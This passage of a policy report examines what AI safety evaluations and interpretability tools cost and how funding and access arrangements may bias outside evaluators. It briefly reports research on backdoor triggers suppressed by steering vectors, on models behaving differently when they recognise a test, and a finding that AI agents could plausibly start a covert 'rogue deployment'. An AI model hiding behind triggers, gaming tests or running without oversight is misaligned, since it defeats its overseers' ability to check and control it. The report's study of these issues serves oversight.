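Upadhyay and colleagues say that interpretability tools transfer reliably between models, and their main evidence is from steering vectors. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In one experiment, Oozeer and colleagues gave small models a hidden trigger that made them misbehave. They found a vector that suppressed the misbehaviour in a model with half a billion parameters, then translated it for models with 1.5 and 3 billion. The trigger's success rate in the larger models fell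 from nearly 100 percent to under 5 percent. Lee and colleagues transferred vectors from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. The two experiments together used less than $80 of GPU time.

These results are encouraging for so little money, but 8 billion parameters is the size of the proposed analog, and the frontier model it would stand in for is larger. Oozeer and colleagues also knew what behaviour they were trying to remove, whereas an auditor would be looking for something unknown that might exist only in the larger model. Independent replication at larger scales would be especially useful because Oozeer, who led the first experiment, also co-wrote the proposal.

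Upadhyay and colleagues concede that some behaviour may appear only at frontier scale and that research on transfer is at an early stage. This is hard to reconcile with their claim of reliability. Analogs may still be a reasonable, cheap way to develop methods and train researchers, but a clean result on an analog would be weak evidence that the full model was safe. Someone with access to the full model would still have to repeat the test on it.

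### The costs developers keep to themselves

Cost figures for frontier models are mostly missing. Google DeepMind has described the storage and size of Gemma Scope 2, but does not seem to have published its chip-hours, staff time or total cost. Kramár and colleagues compare the running costs of probes and language models, but do not give the cost of labelling the data, maintaining the probes or handling their alarms. There also seems to be no public figure for the cost of OpenAI's activation classifiers.

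Anthropic has published enough about Claude 3.5 Haiku to allow a rough guess at the compute used to train its largest transcoder, which had 30 million features and trained on about 16 billion tokens. Ameisen and colleagues' estimate for Gemma 2 9B assumed 5 million features and 3 billion tokens. If each feature required the same compute per token in both cases, Haiku's transcoder would have needed about 123,000 H100-hours, or $308,000. Anthropic hasn't disclosed Haiku's size, and the figure would be higher if Haiku is larger than Gemma 2 9B.

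The salaries could easily exceed that. *Circuit Tracing* lists 27 authors. If each spent an average of three months on the work at $100 an hour, their time would have cost about $1.35 million. Building a transcoder for another model should take less labor, since the methods and much of the software already exist, but Anthropic would have to pay for the computing again.

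## Whether costs fall with experience and repetition

Suppose an evaluator built a cyber test for $1,000,000 last year and builds a similar one for $700,000 this year. The cost may have fallen because its staff became better at the work. They may also have reused half of the old code, paid less for computing, or had an AI model write tasks that people used to write.

Evaluation costs can fall for several reasons, and only savings from practice support the case for a temporary subsidy. Computing will get cheaper whether or not anyone subsidises evaluation. Savings from reuse favour sharing evaluation work, and automation is a reason to pay for one good tool before many separate tests.

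Learning by doing means that costs fall through practice, and a falling price doesn't show that this has happened. Suppose an industry's only cost is computing, which gets 20 percent cheaper each year, while the total number of tests ever built doubles each year. A chart of cost against cumulative output would show a steady 20 percent learning rate even if nobody had learned anything, and building tests faster would not make them cheaper. Competition can also lower prices by forcing sellers to accept less profit.

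### Asking fewer questions

The largest measured savings come from static benchmarks, in which a model answers separate questions instead of working through a long task. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) studied HELM, the Stanford suite, which could require more than $10,000 or 4,000 GPU-hours per model. They drew random samples from the results of 37 models on about 65,000 questions, in 16 groups of tests, to see how much the ranking of the models would change. A tenth of the questions gave nearly the same ranking. Dropping whole groups of tests was much riskier because the ranking depended heavily on which groups remained.

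Flash-HELM builds on this finding. It gives a new model a few questions to estimate its rank, then gives it many more only if it seems to be near the top. In a test on seven models not used to design the procedure, it reduced computation by a factor of up to 200 and changed the ranking only slightly.

A small sample can also estimate the score itself. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) picks 100 of MMLU's 14,000 questions and predicts a model's score on the full set with an average error of under two percentage points. It uses a method from standardised exams that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability, so a few well-chosen questions can replace many similar ones.

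Part of the saving was possible because the extra questions added little. On HELM, neighbouring models often swapped places in the ranking even when they answered every question, so Perlitz and colleagues considered it pointless to discuss which model was best. The saving also came from a single discovery about redundant questions, and once an evaluator has the short version, it costs about the same each time it is used.

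### Shortening agent tests

Agent evaluations have fewer tasks to drop, and each task requires a long run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* keeps only the tasks that between 30 and 70 percent of earlier agents passed. On seven benchmarks, this removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks. An eighth benchmark had only four tasks in that range, too few for the method to work.

The test was reasonably demanding because the agents being ranked were not those used to choose the tasks, and they included agents with unfamiliar scaffolds and agents that joined the leaderboard later. Rankings stayed close to those from the full benchmarks. Scores were harder to predict. At best, predictions explained 90 percent of the variation between agents when the scaffold could be familiar, but 65 percent when it was new.

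This is a serious limitation for safety work, which usually tests whether a model can do something dangerous at all. The paper advises against using the filter for claims about absolute capability. The filter also discards the hardest tasks, which add little to a ranking because nearly every agent fails them. In a cyberattack test, the first success on one of those tasks could be the most important result.

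*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps all the tasks but stops a run once its outcome looks clear. In one 45-step run, an agent fixed the fault in a program with its only change, at step 23, and spent the rest of the run testing. Shi and colleagues trained two small classifiers on past runs, one to recognise coming success and the other coming failure. Both are checked after each step, and the run stops if either is confident enough.

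One study used more than 21,000 agent runs on three benchmarks to test a method that stops runs early and predicts their outcomes. The method was tested on each agent after being trained on the others. It saved 13 to 26 percent of the steps, predicted outcomes with 89 to 97 percent accuracy, and changed agents' average scores by only one or two percentage points. On software repairs it stopped about 35 percent of runs. If it stops 350 runs out of 1,000 and predicts about 95 percent of those outcomes correctly, it records the wrong result for about 18. That many errors is tolerable for a leaderboard, but a safety evaluator might lose the only run in which the model would have completed an attack.

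Another method seems to save far more by not running the agent at all. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) looked for short, cheap questions whose answers predict a model's score on an agent benchmark. They tested the method on 14 models and four agent benchmarks, predicting each model's score with a formula fitted to the other models. The predictions were off by under four percentage points on average, ranked pairs of models correctly about 85 percent of the time, and cost less than 1 percent as much as the full test.

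PACE's saving is much larger than the two- to 3.5-fold saving that the EvalEval post on Hugging Face gave in April 2026 as the best available for agents. But PACE forecasts a score from a pattern among existing models, and a new model may not fit that pattern. Its four benchmarks cover software work and general assistance, so it is untested on dangerous capabilities. An evaluator could sensibly use it to decide which models to put through an expensive test, but a low forecast would be poor grounds for calling a model safe.

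Some tests have barely become cheaper. In METR's RE-Bench, agents train real models, so each attempt takes hours on expensive chips even when the evaluator chooses the tasks well. The Hugging Face post estimates that one pass through RE-Bench's seven environments takes 56 to 336 H100-hours, or $140 to $840. It found no general method for shortening evaluations that involve training. Tests of whether AI can do AI research are therefore likely to stay expensive.

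### What made feature labels cheaper

In July 2024, the non-profit research group EleutherAI reported one of the steepest falls in the cost of interpretability work. It estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods, $8,500 with its own method using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $1,300 with the same method using Llama 3.1.

Costs fell about 150-fold overall, and EleutherAI's figures show why. The older method of checking a label had a model predict how strongly the feature would respond to every word in a passage. EleutherAI asked the model only whether the feature was present, or whether someone had marked the right words. For five passages, this cut the model's input from about 24,000 tokens to 778 and its output from about 1,600 to 12. With the model and prices unchanged, checking became about 38 times cheaper. Switching from Claude to Llama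 then cut the cost of the whole job by a factor of 6.5.

The researchers had learned something in finding a better method, but the comparison gives two prices from the same day, so it can't show whether the next million labels would cost less than the last million.

More careful checking soon offset part of the saving. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) develops the same approach, but its simplest check uses 17,000 input tokens per feature, about 22 times as many as in the July estimate. That check costs $588 per 100,000 features with Llama and $5,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At those rates, checking labels for Gemma Scope's 30 million features would cost about $176,000 with Llama or $1.65 million with Claude, still far less than the $50 million estimated earlier for labelling them by hand. A cruder check, which compares numerical summaries of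 the label and the passages, would cost about $15,000, but the paper recommends it only for rough sorting.

It's also unclear how much a good score on these checks proves. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 stored checks of 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia. In 91 percent of the passages where a feature was active, its strongest response fell on the middle word, because the software had centered the passage on that response. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle word is marked scored 98 percent, where guessing scores 50. The language models that read the labels averaged 84 percent.

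The stored records don't include the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. Under a different assumption about where the marks fell in the wrong examples, the rule scored 88 percent and its lead was no longer statistically clear. The language models rarely seem to have used the same shortcut, though only a few examples could reveal whether they had. The labels may therefore be fine, but a high score is weak evidence of that when the check can be passed without reading the label. The price of a correct label is unknown, because the published prices cover only producing a label and scoring it.

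### Tools that read transcripts and run audits

Steinhardt makes the most direct claim that practice has made evaluation cheaper, about Docent, Transluce's tool for analysing agents' transcripts. The claim is plausible because a tool's makers can fix each fault once for all users, but Steinhardt gives no costs, dates or number of analyses. Docent also relies on language models, which were becoming cheaper and more capable anyway, so any savings may not be due to practice alone.

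Transluce could test the claim by giving the current and older versions of Docent the same transcripts, with known problems hidden in them, and running both on the same language model. If the new version found as many problems with less compute and reviewer time, the improvement would have come from Docent itself.

Even a large improvement might not reduce what evaluators spend. In the earlier example, reading a quarter of 2,400 transcripts cost $20,000 at 20 minutes each. If a tool cut the reading time to five minutes each, the evaluator could read all of them for the same money. That would probably be wise, but the saving per transcript would not show up in total spending.

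Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates more of the work. A person writes a short instruction describing the kind of behaviour to test for. An auditor model then generates a scenario and runs a multi-turn conversation with the model under test, and a judge model evaluates the transcript. People still have to write good instructions and check the evaluations, but they don't have to conduct each conversation themselves.

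Published figures for Petri are more often in tokens than in dollars. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) measured an average of about 717,000 tokens per run for Petri, compared with 422,000 for SimpleAudit, a simpler tool. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, those runs would cost about $3.60 and $2.10. An hour of a specialist's time at $100 would cost as much as about 28 Petri runs.

At that price evaluators can run many more audits, which makes the total cost noticeable again. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) studied ways to make Petri's invented situations more like real use, including spending more computing power on them. Realism is worth paying for because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Of the 181 instructions supplied with Petri 2.0, 149 suited the study, and the researchers used a random 50 for their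 main experiments to save money. Automation therefore replaces much of the labour in an audit with computing, but evaluators have good reasons to buy more computing.

### Cheaper models and more expensive tests

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, among the models offering the best value, the price of running a benchmark at a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The estimate combines past token prices with records of how many tokens models used on three benchmarks, which covered science questions, competition mathematics and software repairs.

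The estimate for software repairs is very uncertain. It is based on 13 data points, and its 90 percent confidence interval ranges from a 32-fold annual fall to an annual rise of almost 50 percent.

For the science questions, prices fell by a factor of 5.3 a year, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to three causes. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4. Competition that cut profit margins accounts for another factor of about 1.2, which they estimate from models with public weights. Anyone can sell access to these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them, and those prices fell slightly more slowly than prices for models in general. The researchers attribute the remaining factor of about 3.2 to better algorithms.

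Developers and chipmakers brought the price down, so the decline doesn't show whether evaluators cut costs with practice. An evaluator running its first test would have saved as much as one running its hundredth.

Yet the cost of running the same benchmarks on the best-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. New top-scoring models tend to be larger and write much longer chains of reasoning, and the extra tokens raised the cost more than the lower price per token reduced it. This estimate rests on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, so the exact range is unreliable.

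Both trends can hold because they concern different models. Suppose a run with this year's best model costs $1,000. Next year, a cheaper model could get the same score for $100 to $200, while a run with the new best model would cost $3,000 to $18,000. Costs would therefore fall for an evaluator checking whether small models have reached the previous year's level, but rise for one that always tests the newest frontier model.

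In a May 2025 talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier describes the same tension and estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues give several reasons why their figure is lower than such estimates. They studied a later period and more models, and they priced whole benchmark runs, so their figure accounts for models that offset cheaper tokens by using more of them.

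Cottier thinks thorough evaluation of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year, while the capabilities soon become cheap enough for many people to use. An evaluator can save money by waiting a year to test for a dangerous capability, but by then attackers can afford to use it too, so falling prices do little to weaken the case for spending early.

### When models outgrow a suite

An evaluator's investment in tasks loses value as models improve. METR's expanded suite, for example, has 228 tasks, but only five would take a person 16 hours or longer. Once a model can do most of the shorter ones, nearly all the information about its limits has to come from those five.

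Five tasks are too few to estimate a model's success rate precisely. If a model solves three of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate on similar tasks runs from 15 to 95 percent. If it solved 30 out of 50, the interval would run from 45 to 74 percent. At the $300 an hour METR used to offer for tasks and its $100 an hour for human baselines, another 45 tasks of 16 hours each would cost about $330,000. That assumes 1.6 human attempts for each usable one, which is optimistic for tasks this long.

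The other 223 tasks can still track smaller models and connect new results to old ones, so the suite keeps part of its value after it can no longer measure frontier models.

Longer tasks also cost more to run. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (July 2026) tests agents on long jobs at a computer's command line. One attempt at a task uses 9.8 million tokens on average, costs $10.80 and takes 89 minutes. On the older benchmarks in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, the median cost per task ranged from $0.18 to $3.26. The models and dates differ, so the comparison is rough.

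The best of 17 models passed 28 percent of those long tasks, which left plenty of room for improvement, but a successor to the benchmark appeared within three months. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) automates task construction, which is probably the most promising response to obsolescence because it lowers evaluators' recurring costs. But if a model writes the tasks for a safety test, someone has to check that they are sound and that they measure a danger people care about.

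A shorter useful life can outweigh the savings from experience in building evaluation suites. Suppose a suite costs $1,000,000 to build. If it stays useful for ten models, it costs $100,000 per model, before running costs. If it lasts for only two, it costs $500,000 per model. If practice makes the next suite 20 percent cheaper and it also lasts for two models, it costs $400,000 per model, still four times as much as the first suite would cost if it lasted for ten.

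To get back to $100,000 per model, the evaluator would have to build a suite for $200,000. At a learning rate of 20 percent, the cost of a suite would fall to that level at about the 148th suite. Making each suite last longer would lower the cost per model much sooner, and the evaluator could do this by including some tasks far beyond what current models can do. Those tasks would look wasteful at first, because every model would fail them, and their human baselines would be expensive.

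### Moving interpretability tools to the next model

Interpretability tools become obsolete even when a new model is no more capable than the old one. A sparse autoencoder trained on the old model can't interpret a new model trained from scratch, because the same position in the list of activations means something different in each model.

Interpretability tools are easier to reuse on a fine-tuned model because it starts from the original's weights and usually stays close to them. *Llama Scope* (2024) is a public set of autoencoders trained on the base 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and also assessed on fine-tuned versions. It was meant partly to spare other researchers from training their own. If a developer updates a model several times between full training runs, such reuse could spread one tool's cost over several releases. The developer would still need to test the tool after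 each update, because fine-tuning may create the behaviour the tool is meant to detect.

There is less evidence of transfer between separately trained models. The steering-vector experiments cited by Upadhyay and colleagues translated single vectors between small models, a much smaller task than translating millions of features. Nobody seems to have shown that a complete set of features from one frontier model can be reused for the next.

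A developer can reuse its knowledge of how to build the tools on a new model, along with software, training settings and labelled examples. If it has already collected and labelled conversations about cyberattacks, it can run them through the new model and fit a new probe without paying experts to label them again. This saves most of the cost of a probe, because the computing is cheap. It saves less on a large transcoder, because the developer has to generate activations, train the tool and label its features again.

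Google DeepMind's two Gemma Scope releases suggest that total costs won't necessarily fall with experience. After the first release, its engineers found ways to skip unnecessary computing, but they also used what they had learned to attempt a more ambitious set of tools. Gemma Scope 2 needed about five times as much stored data as the original. The cost of each comparable autoencoder may well have fallen, but the published figures don't show whether it did.

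### What it would take to measure learning

To estimate a learning rate, a researcher would need figures for a series of suites built by several evaluators. A suitable equation is

ln H = a − b ln n + c ln D + d t

H is the hours of labour spent on the nth suite, n counts the suites built so far, D measures difficulty and t is the date. The coefficient b gives the learning rate. Counting hours instead of dollars prevents wage changes from looking like changes in skill. D controls for difficulty because harder suites could hide real learning, and t controls for improvements that would have come anyway, such as better AI coding assistants.

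The data would also have to cover several things that evaluators rarely publish:

- the hours spent on abandoned tasks and failed human baselines, as well as on the finished suite
- how much code and how many tasks came from earlier suites
- which work an AI model did, and how many tokens it used
- whether evaluators learned from one another, which determines whether n should count one organisation's suites or everyone's

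If every evaluator built suites at the same steady pace, experience and time would rise together, and their effects on cost could not be reliably separated. It would help to compare a group that built six suites in a year with one that built two.

A short series of suites would give only a rough estimate of the learning rate. Suppose the true rate is 20 percent and costs also vary by about 30 percent from suite to suite for unrelated reasons. Even in a simple version of the equation, with only n on the right, eight suites would typically give a 95 percent range from about zero to 36 percent. Sixteen would narrow it to roughly 9 to 30 percent. In the earlier subsidy example, a rate of 20 percent required about $742,000 of public money and a rate of 5 percent required about $47 million. The eight-suite range includes both rates, so the government could not tell from it which amount to expect.

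No published series seems to meet this standard. The closest candidates each lack something essential.

| Source | What it reports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt on Docent | A statement that repeated use lowered costs | Costs, dates and the number of uses |
| EleutherAI | The price of old and new labelling methods on one day | Any change in cost as one method is repeated |
| *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* | The cost of 242 sets of agent runs | The cost of building the tests |
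| Gundlach and colleagues | The price of benchmark runs over 19 months, adjusted for performance | Evaluators' labour and experience |
| Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope | The size and storage needs of two generations of tools | Staff time, and two comparable products |

AISI could probably fill the gap soonest, because it has built a series of cyber ranges and has estimated how long a person would take to complete at least one of them. Suppose its first range cost $300,000 and would take an expert 20 hours, while a later one cost $450,000 and would take 60 hours. The cost per range would have risen by half, but the cost per hour of expert difficulty would have fallen from $15,000 to $7,500. Hours are an imperfect measure, since a short attack on a well-defended network can be harder than a long one on an open network. Even so, publishing the cost and estimated hours for each range would reveal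 more about whether costs fall with experience than any of the sources in the table.

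## Who funds and supplies the work, and whether the payer shapes the findings

AISI can spend five months building a cyber range because British taxpayers fund it. Most other outside evaluators depend on donors, investors or the companies they examine. The funding source affects how much testing gets done and may also affect the findings.

### Suppliers and their money

Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field outside the developers' own teams consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

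| Supplier | Examples | Usual source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own teams | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | The developer |
| Government bodies | UK AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the EU AI Office | Taxpayers |
| Non-profits | METR, Transluce, SecureBio | Mostly donors |
| Companies | Vals AI, Goodfire, Accenture | Investors and clients |
| Universities | Stanford, Oxford | Research grants, sometimes free credits from developers |

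The most widely quoted sums measure different things. CNBC (2026) reports that METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, and that Vals AI announced a $40 million investment round. METR had also received about $17 million of a $38 million philanthropic award, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). The largest sum comes from a report by The Information, relayed in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, that OpenAI considered buying the interpretability company Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down.

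| Organisation | Amount | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| METR | $13.6 million | Contributions in 2024 |
| METR | About $17 million | Share of an award announced in October 2024 |
| METR | About $71 million | Commitments raised over six months in 2026 |
| Vals AI | $40 million | Investment round in August 2026 |
| Goodfire | Over $5 billion | Price OpenAI reportedly considered paying for the company |
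| UK AISI | £100 million | Government's initial commitment in 2023 to the taskforce that became AISI |
| US AI Safety Institute | Up to $10 million | Congress's allocation for fiscal 2024 |
| European Commission | About €9 million | Tender in 2025 for outside help with assessing AI risks |

None of these figures is a current annual budget. METR's $71 million, spread over three years, would be about $24 million a year, less than twice what it received in 2024. The public funding figures are older still. The US institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and AISI has grown well beyond the taskforce that the £100 million was meant to start.

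Funding also depends on what each funder wants. Vals AI measures how well models do the work of particular industries, which clients will pay to know, and it has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year. METR studies whether people could lose control of AI, and few customers pay for that research. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. Developers are unlikely to commission a finding like this for their marketing.

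METR employs fewer than 50 full-time staff. Developers with tens of billions of dollars can outbid it for almost anyone it wants to hire.

### How a client can influence its examiner

Under an auditee-pays arrangement, the company under examination hires and pays its examiner. This can distort the findings even if every evaluator is honest.

Suppose a model is borderline, and each of five honest evaluators has an even chance of judging it safe enough. If the developer is assigned one evaluator at random, it has a 50 percent chance of a favourable report. If it can consult all five in private and publish the report it prefers, the chance rises to 97 percent. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor in this way.

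The hope of repeat business gives the evaluator its own reason to be lenient. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the auditor's worry to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?" For example, an evaluator that earned $500,000 per contract and had a 90 percent chance of renewal each time could expect nine more contracts. If an honest but harsh report cut the chance of the next renewal to 50 percent, with later renewals back at 90, it could expect only five. The report would cost it $2 million in expected revenue, four times the fee it earned for writing it.

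A developer can also decide what the evaluator looks at and for how long, so even honest findings may leave out what matters most. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material to review in their six days at OpenAI that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they judged much less reliable than human researchers.

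A company can also have control over what the public sees. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published principles for outside assessors in September 2026, including time to fix findings before publication. This delay is sensible when a finding would help an attacker, but when a finding is merely embarrassing, it gives the company time to prepare its answer. Readers often can't tell which kind of finding caused the delay.

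Personal ties can matter as much as contracts. METR has disclosed that some people working on one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. Evaluators may also hold shares in a developer they used to work for, or hope to work for one later. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between evaluators and developers, and compulsory disclosure of financial relationships.

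The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing the company's accounts, and it ignored signs of fraud, as Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recount in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. But one scandal doesn't show how often payment changes an auditor's findings, or whether paying auditors differently would help. Four economists tested both questions in India.

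### The Gujarat experiment

The state of Gujarat required certain highly polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who reported to the state pollution regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat.

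They chose 233 factories at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one for the two years of the experiment. The new system made four changes:

- The factory no longer picked its auditor, who came by random assignment.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Separate technical staff went back to a random sample of factories and measured the pollution again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those checks.

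Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors chose a number that would pass.

Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference wasn't simply due to the experiment recruiting more honest people.

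Better reports also led the factories to pollute less. Pollution at factories in the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the variation among factories, and most of the fall came from the worst polluters.

The experiment tested its main changes together, so it doesn't show which of them a government could safely leave out. For example, central payment might do little without the checks, because an auditor whose work nobody checks can save money by inventing the readings. Gujarat's regulator later introduced random assignment across the state.

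### What carries over to AI

An AI developer that picks and pays its evaluator is in the same position as a Gujarati factory, and its evaluator has the same reason to please it. The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence available that this arrangement can corrupt findings on a large scale, and that changing it can fix much of the problem.

Checks on evaluators can also be adapted to AI evaluation. In the hypothetical suite of 100 tasks described earlier, testing one more model cost about $70,000, so repeating a random fifth of the tasks would cost about $14,000. If a dishonest evaluator had altered the results of ten tasks, the repeated tasks would include at least one of them about 90 percent of the time.

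Repeating a test is less informative for an AI model than for a factory chimney, which gives roughly the same reading twice in a week. A model may carry out an attack on one attempt and fail the next nine, so a different result on the second test proves little. The checker would have to compare success rates over many attempts, or read the original transcripts to see whether the evaluator recorded the results correctly. The checker would also need the same access as the first evaluator, which developers are reluctant to give even once.

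Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant. It takes much more judgement to apply a capability threshold such as OpenAI's, which depends on whether a model can attack hardened systems without human help. A lenient AI evaluator could interpret the threshold generously, use a small token budget or choose a weak scaffold, and still publish accurate results.

Duflo and colleagues could measure an average effect because they had 473 factories. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so nobody could learn much from running the same experiment on them. Random assignment also requires interchangeable auditors, but SecureBio's biologists cannot stand in for a team that tests models for deception.

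The most important difference is that the law required the factories to be audited, and a regulator that could punish them read the reports. Most frontier developers submit to outside evaluation voluntarily, so a company could refuse access to a randomly assigned evaluator it disliked. The 80 percent improvement is therefore a reason to try the Gujarat rules where audits are compulsory, but a poor forecast of their effect where companies can refuse them.

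### Refusing the fee

An evaluator can avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by not taking money from the companies it evaluates. METR said it accepted no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. More generally, it says the only compensation it takes from AI companies or their employees is access to their products without having to pay for all the computing power it uses.

METR admits that this free computing and its work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Developers can withdraw both, and an evaluator of frontier models that loses access has little left to evaluate, even if someone else pays its salaries.

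Adan and colleagues offer a stricter test of independence than whether the evaluator takes a fee. They ask whether evaluators can choose what to test without the developer's approval, publish without restriction, keep working from one model to the next, and look for serious faults without risking their access. METR's own funds help it keep working across models, but a developer can still obstruct all four.

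The Hugging Face report shows that dependence on access doesn't always stop an evaluator from publishing damaging findings, since METR published the scale of an incident that badly damaged OpenAI's reputation. It is harder to know when an evaluator has softened a report, or has not proposed a test because it expected a refusal.

### Pledges to let evaluators in

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company. On September 12, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, with "employee-like access".

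Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, a consulting firm. AI specialists from Accenture's Faculty business would test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays Accenture directly because, it said, the work was urgent and there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. It said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long run. METR and other non-profits were discussing smaller pilots with Anthropic, using their own funds.

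The evaluators with the deepest access were the ones the developer paid. Accenture also has a separate deal with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies, and the two firms' press releases didn't mention the possible conflict of interest. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's evaluation fees, but a small non-profit might not be. Still, Accenture could lose the other business if Anthropic resented its findings, and unfavorable findings would make the tools harder to sell. Arthur Andersen had a similar mix of roles at Enron, where it was both auditor and consultant.

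### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation (quoted in Zvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). Two of the three had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to an NPR story carried by KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

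Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that the dismissals signaled to remaining staff that they should keep quiet.

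OpenAI gave a different account in an October 9 statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said an internal investigation had found that the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, as well as a serious breach of trust beyond what they described in their open letter. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

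These statements don't settle who is right, because OpenAI has not described the breach and the researchers can't prove that an unstated reason was the real one. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, even if the people it suspects are critics.

Either way, the dispute matters for evaluation because outside evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look. An employee who doesn't know which conversations could get them fired will probably say less. A written rule about what staff may tell evaluators, with a right to appeal to someone outside management, would protect honest employees and make a real leak easier to prove.

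Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That did not happen, at least not entirely. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

### What the assessors may see and publish

| Assessor | Its task at OpenAI | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
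| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | The scope is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internals during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce has published the fullest terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce takes no payment for the six-week pilot, but OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI also approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access, and sees the report before publication so it can request redactions.

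Transluce also won some protections. It has editorial control over its report, will list the requests OpenAI refused, and can say publicly if a restriction affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an unredacted version, and Transluce can take disagreements to that committee. These terms may not expose a hidden problem, but they will let readers see what Transluce couldn't examine.

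Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right for Apollo to explain the limits of its work. Apollo is sending six people for four months, which would be about $416,000 of labour at $100 an hour. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The two can be hard to separate, since the strongest evidence of a problem inside a company is often confidential.

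Goodfire's role looks more like consulting. OpenAI's researchers will use Goodfire's findings to debug and improve models, which may well make the models safer. But outsiders can't rely much on a report written mainly for the client, and OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire is another reason for doubt.

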